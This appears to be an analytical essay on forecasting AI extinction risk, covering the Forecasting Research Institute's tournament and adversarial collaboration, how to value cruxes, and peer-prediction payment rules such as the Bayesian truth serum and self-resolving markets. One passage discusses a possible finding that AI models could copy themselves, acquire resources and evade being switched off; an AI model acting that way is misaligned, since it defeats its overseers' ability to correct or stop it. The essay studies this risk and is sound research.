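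To reward accuracy on the short-term questions, the institute set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030. It used a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. The Brier score is one such rule. If a forecaster believes that the probability is p but reports r, the average penalty rises by

(r − p)².

If a payer deducts $1,000 times the Brier score from a bonus, a forecaster who believes an event is 50% likely and reports 60% loses $10 on average. One who believes that AI has a 0.38% chance of causing extinction and reports 3% loses 69 cents on average. Superforecasters ended up at 0.38% and AI experts at 3%, and this rule would give them almost no reason to choose carefully between the two figures. Some other rules penalise such errors more heavily, but few participants would still be alive in 2100 to collect a bonus.

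For the long-term questions, the institute therefore asked people for their own estimates without rewarding accuracy. It also asked them to predict what superforecasters and experts would say and rewarded accurate predictions, a method called reciprocal scoring.

The tournament awarded separate cash prizes for persuasion, based on teammates' votes for the most useful comments and explanations. This check is easy to run because the people who read an argument also judge it. But a vote doesn't show that anyone changed a forecast, and teammates may reward the best statement of a view they already hold.

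### Four months of argument

The table gives the median estimates at the end of the tournament. For AI and nuclear weapons, the experts are specialists in that subject.

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons cause human extinction | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

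Experts weren't more pessimistic about everything. On asteroids and other natural causes of extinction, the two groups gave almost identical estimates of about 0.004%.

When the participants first answered alone, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. Over four months, the gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, and the experts' estimate went from 12 times the superforecasters' to about 8 times. Only the experts moved towards the other group, since the superforecasters also lowered their estimate slightly after months of discussion with people who knew more about AI.

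Even the change in the experts' forecasts may have had little to do with argument. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Suppose five experts start at 1%, 3%, 6%, 10% and 20%, a median of 6%. If the two most worried leave, the median falls to 3% although nobody has changed their mind. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that news about AI safety might also have reassured people. He doubted that the dropouts had made the final figures unrepresentative.

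Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side changed the other's views much. They suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, especially on distant questions, where no result would soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

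The pattern in the forecasts has another possible explanation. Someone who expects AI to improve exponentially may make ordinary forecasts for the next two years and extraordinary ones for 2100. Karger made a similar point in the interview when he said that an exponential curve is very hard to tell from a flat line near its start. The overestimates are better evidence of bias, since expecting exponential growth is no reason to misjudge other people's opinions.

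The format probably made persuasion harder too. One participant, commenting under the institute's announcement, described a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Feedback often took more than a week, the participant said, and by then they had forgotten the details of their forecast. Karger said he would ask fewer questions next time and give the debates more structure. The experts were volunteers, and 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so their median may not represent AI experts in general.

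A survey of the public raised a more basic doubt about these estimates. Several hundred people recruited online gave AI a median 2% chance of causing extinction by 2100, between the figures from the two groups in the tournament. When the institute showed them the probabilities of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked again, their median fell to one in 30 million. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained.

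The Future Fund offered $500,000 for an analysis that roughly halved a similar estimate. Showing members of the public a list of examples lowered their estimate by a factor of 600,000, without any new argument about AI. Superforecasters and experts are probably harder to sway with such a list, but the institute had not tried it on them when Karger gave his interview.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

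Critics of the tournament could say that it covered too many subjects for anyone to discuss AI properly. The Forecasting Research Institute answered with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It published the results in 2024 and summarised them in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

Eleven of the 22 participants were worried about AI risk. The other 11 were sceptical, and nine of those were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other people in effective altruism recommended the worried participants, so the funder helped to choose one side. Recruiting them this way was still a reasonable response to complaints that the tournament's experts had not been the best people to make the case for concern.

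For about eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online, held video calls and heard from outside experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 30. If those hours were typical, the participants' time was worth about $60,000 at $50 an hour, close to the estimated cost of the Covid debate.

The sceptics initially gave a median estimate of 0.1% for the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the worried group's median was 25%. Both groups finished close to these estimates. Karger thought they largely understood each other's arguments by then, and he saw no evidence that spending 1,000 hours each would have produced agreement. The journal version, Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), presents the project as exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration.

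The participants did find out more precisely where they disagreed. Both groups expected AI to surpass people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the worried group 88%. They were also fairly close on a broader set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, which included extinction and cases where AI halved the population or worse and greatly reduced human wellbeing. The sceptics gave this set a 30% chance and the worried group 40%.

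Karger concluded that much of the disagreement is about when AI will become dangerous. He may be right, but the 1,000-year question also covers broader outcomes than the question about 2100. If the yearly risk never changed, a 30% chance over 1,000 years would mean nearly 3% by 2100, almost 30 times the sceptics' figure for existential catastrophe. The sceptics may expect the danger much later, or they may think the broader outcomes are far more likely than an existential catastrophe. Asking about the same outcomes at both dates would separate these explanations.

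### Calculating what a crux is worth

The participants also looked for cruxes that events would settle by 2030. They estimated the probability of dozens of possible events and said how worried they would be if each one happened.

Let p be a person's present estimate of the risk and q the probability they give to the event. Let p₁ be their estimate if the event happens and p₀ their estimate if it doesn't. Someone with consistent beliefs must have

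p = qp₁ + (1 − q)p₀.

A simple measure of what the crux is worth to that person is the average size of the change they expect:

q|p₁ − p| + (1 − q)|p₀ − p|.

A dramatic event can have no value by this measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's published code includes an example of someone who puts the risk at 3% and sees a 15% chance of a cyberattack that kills or injures at least 100 people before 2030. This person's estimate would still be 3% after such an attack, so learning about it would not test their view.

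One of the strongest cruxes for the worried group was whether an independent body such as METR would conclude that the best AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade attempts to switch them off. (Another was a war of at least a year between major powers, which might lead governments to rush AI development.) The sceptics gave the METR finding about a 1% chance, and said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. To be consistent, they must lower their estimate to about 0.09% if there is no such finding. The table compares the sceptics' figures with those of a worried person, which are invented apart from the 25% starting point.

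| | Sceptic | Worried person |
|---|---|---|
| Present estimate of the risk | 0.1% | 25% |
| Chance of the finding by 2030 | 1% | 50% |
| Estimate if it happens | 1% | 30% |
| Estimate if it doesn't | 0.09% | 20% |
| Average expected change | 0.02 points | 5 points |

The sceptic would multiply their risk estimate by ten if the finding came, but they expect to learn almost nothing from investigating the crux because they are nearly sure the finding won't come.

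The sceptic and the worried person are now 24.9 points apart. The finding would widen the gap to 29 points, because the worried person's estimate would rise by more points than the sceptic's. Without the finding, the gap would shrink to 19.9 points. By 2030, the crux would narrow the gap to an average of about 20 points on the sceptic's probabilities, but only to about 24.5 on the worried person's.

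They disagree about this because people with consistent beliefs never expect evidence to move their estimate in a particular direction. If they did, they would have changed it already. So each expects most of the change to come from the other.

Among the real participants, the best short-term crux would on average close only about one point of the 25-point gap. This result disappointed Karger the most. He had hoped that the two groups expected different things to happen by 2030, and that events would show which group was right.

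Measuring one crux at a time may understate how much people will learn by 2030. A finding that raises a sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1% multiplies the odds by about ten. Three independent findings of that strength would raise it to about 51%. In practice the findings would overlap, so the combined change would be smaller. Asking about every combination is impractical, because 30 yes-or-no questions have more than a billion possible sets of answers.

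The participants may also be wrong about how they would respond to new evidence. A sceptic who says that a METR finding would raise their estimate to 1% might instead find reasons to distrust METR when the finding came out. Others might change their minds far more than they predicted.

### Scoring the first AI forecasts

By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared the groups' accuracy. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each gave to the progress that AI systems actually made.

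| AI test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, broad knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, someone who had trusted both groups equally should now favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But the same rapid improvement in language models probably explains all four, in which case they count as little more than one result and the odds are perhaps 3 to 1.

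The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the experts had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The experts' median forecast was 0.6 million tonnes, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million.

On the settled questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups did much better than members of the public, but individual participants did not beat the simple methods of assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than one person's forecast, though there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend. A payer who wants only a short-term forecast may therefore not need months of discussion.

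The institute had hoped to use forecasters' short-term accuracy to judge whose views on extinction to trust. It found almost no correlation between that accuracy and how worried forecasters were about the long-term risks.

This result doesn't show that both views of AI risk are equally sound. The settled questions ranged from hydrogen prices to bioweapons, so skill at most of them may be weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI. Many also concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or trends that continued, which gave good forecasters few chances to stand out. And someone can be right about how quickly AI will improve but wrong about whether people can control it.

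More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the experts will have given that outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given that outcome only 1.09 times the probability that the experts did, so we would learn very little from the answer both groups expect.

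### What the money bought

The tournament, which earned the institute its $75,000 award, and the adversarial collaboration identified where the two sides disagree and produced a list of questions with dates attached. Neither reached a verdict on AI risk. The two sides are fairly close on what AI will be able to do. In the tournament, experts expected advanced AI by 2046 and superforecasters by 2060. They disagreed much more about its effects. AI experts gave a 25% chance that annual world economic growth would exceed 15% at some point before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2–3%.

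That can help a funder decide which arguments to pay for next. Sceptics and worried people already agree about whether AI will match human abilities by 2100, so an essay on why such abilities would or wouldn't transform the economy would better address their disagreement.

The list of questions was less successful. Avital Morris, writing with the institute, notes that experts and superforecasters often gave similar short-term forecasts despite disagreeing strongly about extinction, which means many of the answers won't help show which group is right. Morris argues that organisers who care as much about good questions as about accurate forecasts should reward both with equal rigour.

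There is a good case for paying critics to turn an objection the payer can't verify, such as "AI progress will slow before it becomes dangerous", into a dated question on which the two sides disagree. To check that a critic has done this, the payer only needs to ask people on each side how likely the event is and how high they think the risk would be with and without it. This takes minutes, and no one has to judge whether the objection is correct.

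Suppose a payer offers $1,000 for every point by which a question would narrow the gap on average. In the invented example above, the METR question would narrow it by 4.9 points using the sceptic's probabilities and 0.4 using the worried person's. If the payer used the lower figure, the question's writer would earn about $400, and nobody could make money from a question that only one side considers a fair test. The best question from the adversarial collaboration would have earned around $1,000, based on the institute's own estimate.

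Participants could cheat by exaggerating how much a result would change their minds, either to look open-minded or to help a friend who wrote the question. To check for this, the payer could hold back half the reward until the question resolved, then ask the same people for their estimates again. The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up LEAP, a panel of experts it surveys about AI every month. A standing panel would make the check easier, because the payer could see how much its members' forecasts were moving before the result came in.

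The main objection to paying for cruxes is that the questions people can settle soon may not be the ones that matter. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, a paper on how to run such tournaments, names the trade-off between rigour and relevance as the first problem to manage. A bounty for questions that resolve by 2030 would attract many questions about test scores, which are easy to define and look up. Participants in the adversarial collaboration spent weeks searching for better questions, and their best one would still have left about 96% of the gap.

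Karger suspects that some of the remaining disagreement has little to do with AI. In the tournament, people who worried more about AI also tended to worry more about pandemics and nuclear war, perhaps because they think the world is fragile in general. He would like to ask both sides how close the world came to nuclear disaster during the Cold War. Waiting until 2030 won't answer that question, so someone who paid only for answers to questions with a resolution date would pay nothing for a good argument about it. A judged debate, like the one about Covid, would suit it better.

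The failure to find a strong crux is still useful, because it gives funders who expected to learn the answer by 2030 a reason not to postpone decisions until then. Morris suggests forecasting what would happen under different policies, and Karger wonders whether the two sides already agree about what to do. Some evidence suggests they do. When the institute asked the tournament's participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce these risks, both superforecasters and experts gave the largest share to AI.

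## Payment rules that need no known answer

The extinction tournament paid people to predict one another's estimates. Economists and computer scientists have studied such payments, called peer prediction, for more than twenty years. A payer who can't check an answer compares it with other people's answers, using a formula that makes honesty each person's best strategy as long as everyone else is honest.

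Paying people to agree can reward them for misreporting what they think. Suppose a funder asks a panel of readers whether an objection is convincing, and everyone initially gives it a 20% chance of being sound. Readers find a sound objection convincing 70% of the time and an unsound one 20% of the time. A reader who finds this one convincing should raise her estimate of that chance to 47%, which means the next reader has only a 43% chance of finding it convincing too. If the funder pays her for matching the next reader's answer, she can expect to earn more by saying she wasn't convinced.

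Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser solved this problem in 2005 in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. The funder treats each reader's answer as a forecast of the next reader's answer. If a reader says she was convinced, the funder records a 43% forecast that the next reader was convinced, and if she says she wasn't, it records 24%. It then scores that forecast against the next reader's answer with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. A reader who was convinced believes the chance is 43%, so lying raises her average penalty by (0.43 − 0.24)², or about 0.036. If the funder deducts $1,000 times the score, lying costs her about $36 on average.

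To calculate those forecasts, the funder must know how likely the objection was to be sound and how often readers make mistakes. Nobody knows either of these for an objection to a premise about AI risk.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, Drazen Prelec, a behavioural economist at MIT, proposed a payment rule he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the group will give each possible answer. People must still share the same starting beliefs, but the payer no longer needs to know what those beliefs are.

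Let x̄ₖ be the share who actually give answer k, ȳₖ the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and yₖ one person's own prediction. A person who gives answer k scores

log(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ log(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ).

The first term is positive if the answer is "surprisingly popular", meaning more common than people predicted. The second term, summed over all possible answers j, penalizes inaccurate predictions. It is zero for someone who predicts every share exactly, and α sets its weight.

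In this example, ten people answer whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Six say yes and expect 20% of the group to say no. The other four correctly say no, because the capital is Harrisburg, but expect only 30% of the group to say no because they know the mistake is common. The geometric mean of the predictions for "no" is 23.5%, while the actual share is 40%. The table uses natural logarithms and sets α to 1.

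| | The four who say no | The six who say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the answer | 0.53 | −0.23 |
| Score for the prediction | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| Total | 0.51 | −0.34 |

At $10 a point, each person who was right gains $5.08 and each person who was wrong loses $3.39. The gains and losses cancel out, so the payer only has to cover a flat fee for taking part.

Honesty pays because people can treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who believes the answer is no has reason to expect more noes than the rest of the group expects. Prelec's proof assumes a very large group, in which no single person can noticeably change the averages, so it doesn't strictly cover these ten people.

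MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* page lists projects that apply the method to chess, medical diagnosis, artistic judgements and political forecasts. It also lists a 2017 *Nature* paper in which Prelec and two colleagues used surprising popularity to choose the answer itself. In the example, that method would give "no", although most of the group said yes.

### Which minorities gain

The truth serum rewards a minority that is larger than people expect. Such a minority could exist in a field where many researchers privately doubt a premise but assume their colleagues accept it. The Noisy Channel's *Pluralistic Ignorance and Bayesian Truth Serum* (2010) points out that a market on other people's opinions can miss such doubts, because everyone bets on what they imagine the majority believes. If 30% of researchers reject the premise, but researchers predict on average that 10% will, the truth serum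 gives each doubter log(0.3/0.1), or 1.10, for the answer.

The same 30% would score −0.29 if the predictions averaged 40%, however good their reasons were. Critics with a famous objection could easily be in this position. In the extinction tournament, the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was, and this mistake would have lowered the score for their own answer under the truth serum.

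A lone critic can do much worse. Suppose one researcher in 100 discovers a reason to reject a premise, while the predicted share of rejections averages 5%. If she rejects the premise, she scores log(0.01/0.05), or −1.61. If she accepts it like everyone else, she scores 0.05. She knows her idea is new, so she can't treat her own opinion as evidence that others share it, and the argument for honesty no longer applies to her. If the predictions had averaged 0.5%, rejecting the premise would have scored 0.69.

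The payer could show everyone the dissenter's argument before asking for their answers. The dissenter would then gain if it convinced more people than the group expected. But every reader who agreed with her would earn the same for that answer, so she would get nothing extra for having found the argument.

### Predicting another group's forecast

Reciprocal scoring is a simpler method. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues divide forecasters with strong records into separate teams and pay each person more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if all the forecasters expect one another to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

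They could also converge on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who must say how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and who win a prize only if they all agree. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Once all three give the same answer, whichever it is, nobody gains by being the only one to change. But if everyone knows that one of the three always models carefully, and that careful modelling leads everybody to the same number, only 500 million is stable.

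AI risk doesn't meet that last condition. After months of work, the tournament's superforecasters and AI experts still differed by a factor of eight.

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers would soon be known. They recruited 1,479 people online and kept 1,284 after excluding those who rushed, failed attention checks or gave inconsistent forecasts. Participants predicted ten quantities for 30 June, including the oil price, the temperature in New York and new Covid deaths in India. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups. In the first, the five people closest to the real outcomes won $100 each. In the second, the prizes went to the five closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. In the third, the researchers drew the winners by lot.

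The table shows each group's median error relative to the average in the lottery group, in standard deviations. Lower numbers mean greater accuracy.

| | Central forecasts | Full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Scored against real outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| The superforecasters themselves | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The two scored groups performed almost identically on the central forecasts, which were the main measure. On the full range, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse, a statistically significant difference. Both groups beat the lottery group on both measures.

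This is good evidence that people will work as hard to predict a skilled panel's forecasts as to predict actual events. But these questions suited the method. Participants had a link to past data for each one, and the superforecasters had a proven record on short-term questions, which no panel has for predicting extinctions.

Karger and colleagues also asked two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters to estimate how various policies would affect US Covid deaths. The teams never communicated, yet they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Despite this agreement, their forecasts of the epidemic itself were too low. In August 2020 their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths for the year, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000 and gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000. Almost 317,000 people had died that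 year by the end of September.

### How a prize can hide dissent

After the Covid exercise, 19 forecasters completed an anonymous survey, and seven of them admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. They said the difference averaged only 15%. The most common reason was that their own team's median seemed a good guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong. Four people thought the other team might be biased, and three thought it might lack information that they had.

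A dissenter has a stronger reason to misreport. Suppose a forecaster cares about being right with weight a and about the prize with weight b. In Karger and colleagues' model, her best forecast is a weighted average,

(aT + bG) / (a + b),

where T is her honest estimate and G is what she expects the other group to say. They assume that everyone receives unbiased evidence and therefore has no reason to expect others to differ, which makes T and G equal. But a critic who puts a risk at 30% may expect the group to say 3%. If she gives both aims equal weight, she reports 16.5%. If the prize matters four times as much as the truth, she reports 8.4%. A larger prize may make her work harder, but it also makes her hide more of her disagreement.

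Karger and colleagues address private information by using large teams that share what they know. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. That works for an obscure news article, but if each person has a 1% chance of thinking of an unusual idea, the chance that all 50 miss it is about 60%.

In a variant that would not require critics to hide their views, a funder could pay people to predict the forecasts of both AI sceptics and worried researchers. This would reward critics for understanding the people they criticise, though it wouldn't show who was right. Similarly, Karger and colleagues describe a study in which Scoblic and others distinguished four schools of thought on China and argued that the best forecasters would be able to predict what each would say.

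Reciprocal scoring could also be used to pay judges. *Improving judgments of existential risk* proposes it for judging how insightful an explanation is, as well as for forecasts. Open Philanthropy could have paid two panels of judges for accurately predicting each other's ratings of the essays in its contest. The judges would then have had a financial reason to read carefully, but also to mark down an essay they admired if they expected the other panel to dislike it.

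### Markets that settle themselves

A prediction market normally pays out once the outcome of an event is known. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that uses its last forecast in place of the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and give their own probability. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and the others earn money for moving the market towards the last forecast.

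If a forecaster moves the market from q to q′ and the final forecast is r, she earns

r log(q′ / q) + (1 − r) log((1 − q′) / (1 − q)).

A critic who raises the probability from 20% to 40% scores 0.20 if the market ends at 50%, and −0.19 if it ends at 10%. She makes money if it ends above about 29%. This rule suits a lone critic better than the truth serum does, because she profits from being early if later forecasters agree with her. In the basic design, though, those forecasters see only her number and have to infer her reasons.

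A forecaster might also exaggerate to influence the last forecaster. Srinivasan and colleagues prevent this by having at least k people forecast after anyone whose pay depends on the last forecast. Each of them brings new evidence, which dilutes the earlier forecaster's influence. If k is large enough, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning nobody can expect to gain by being the only one to lie.

The proof rests on five assumptions:

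- Everyone reasons perfectly, cares only about average winnings, and knows that the others do too.
- Everyone starts with the same beliefs and interprets evidence in the same way.
- Different evidence leads to different forecasts, so people can work out what earlier forecasters knew.
- Each person's evidence is independent of everyone else's, once the true answer is given.
- Everyone's evidence is at least slightly informative, but nobody's is overwhelming.

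The formula for k shows how demanding these are. The final forecast that a person expects can differ from her honest belief by at most

¼ × ((1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)) × (1 − δ)ᵏ,

where η is the lowest probability of any piece of evidence and δ measures how informative the evidence is. If each forecaster gets a clue that points the right way 70% of the time, 45 later forecasters are enough to keep the gap below one percentage point. If the clues are right 60% of the time, it takes 149. Few people are well informed about the long-term risks of AI, and many of them have read the same reports, so a payer would struggle to find 149 with independent evidence.

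Experiments with self-resolving markets have been fairly encouraging. In one, described in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), people drew balls from an urn and traded on the share that were black. The self-resolving market was as accurate as an ordinary one, although the traders may not have understood the difference. In a 2012 experiment, three self-resolving designs did slightly worse than an ordinary market. Ahlstrom-Vij's *Self-resolving Information Markets* found the two types "practically equivalent" in average accuracy. An earlier laboratory study by Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams, *Self-resolving information markets* (2018), found very similar trading in both.

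These experiments support the general idea more than they support the 2023 design, which its inventors said still needed empirical tests. People who disagree about AI also lack the shared starting point and independent draws that an urn provides.

### Empty answers and collusion

People can defeat many of these rules by all giving the same answer without thinking. Srinivasan and colleagues' market pays nothing for this, because someone who repeats the previous forecast doesn't improve it. But an honest forecast may take days of work, and their proof doesn't account for that effort. A forecaster who expects to earn $50 for three days' research might prefer to copy the last number and earn nothing.

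The most common remedy in the literature needs many similar questions. The payer compares how often two people agree on the same question with how often their answers match on different questions. If they agree 80% of the time on the same essay and their answers match 50% of the time on different essays, the payer rewards them for the 30-point difference. If they call every essay sound, both figures are 100% and they earn nothing. A funder with 135 essays could use this method, but it wouldn't work for someone with a single question about AI risk.

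Collusion is harder to stop. Suppose ten people answer a question under the truth serum, and all predict that 5% will reject a premise. Nobody really rejects it, but three friends agree to say they do. Rejection is then six times as common as predicted. With α set to 1, each friend scores 1.47, and each of the seven honest people loses 0.63. At $100 a point, the friends make $440 between them.

For reciprocal scoring, Karger and colleagues suggest hiding who is on which team, watching how forecasters reason, and using more than two teams. These measures make it harder for friends to coordinate, but they require the payer to know who is taking part. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) raises the same problem for open markets when it considers using self-resolving markets to decide how relevant one claim is to another. If a market doesn't verify identities, the payer can require a certain number of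 later trades but can't tell whether different people made them.

### Two camps with different starting beliefs

*Carroll Mechanisms* also describes the final trader as "extremely powerful", and discusses the case where traders belong to two groups with different starting beliefs. One group may be paid according to the other's beliefs.

The adversarial collaboration on AI risk had two such groups, one with a median estimate of 25% and a group of sceptics with a median of 0.1%. If the last forecaster is equally likely to come from either group and reports honestly, everyone else earns most on average by forecasting about 12.5%, which neither group believes. If nine out of ten forecasters are sceptics, the best forecast is 2.6%, so the market would be measuring the mix of people in it.

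Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several final forecasts or, if the payer has enough trusted people, having them forecast last. Averaging reduces the influence of any one person but not that of the larger camp. Trusted people would in effect be judges, so critics could object to the choice of judges, as they did in Open Philanthropy's contest.

Other researchers have tried to weaken the assumption of shared beliefs. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, calls this assumption the "biggest barrier to practical application" of the method. Its main new theorem shows that a large and diverse enough pool of participants can make honesty the best policy even when their starting beliefs differ. Developers can then use peer prediction scores as a training reward, so that models learn to answer honestly and informatively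 without anyone checking the answers.

Language models would also make it cheap to find 149 forecasters for a self-resolving market. But 149 copies of one model, given the same documents, would probably make the same mistakes and add little independent evidence. Models from different companies would help less than the same number of independent forecasters, because they learn from much of the same text. If an objection were missing from that text, or if most of the writers had dismissed it, the models might all reject it for the same reason.

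A payer could test any of these rules by mixing objections with known answers into the ones it can't check. A good rule would reward most of the sound objections and few of the unsound ones. Those two shares would estimate s and f, the judges' acceptance rates, which nobody can calculate without an answer key. The estimates might not hold for objections to premises, which are harder to judge, but a rule that failed on objections with known answers would be a poor choice for the rest.
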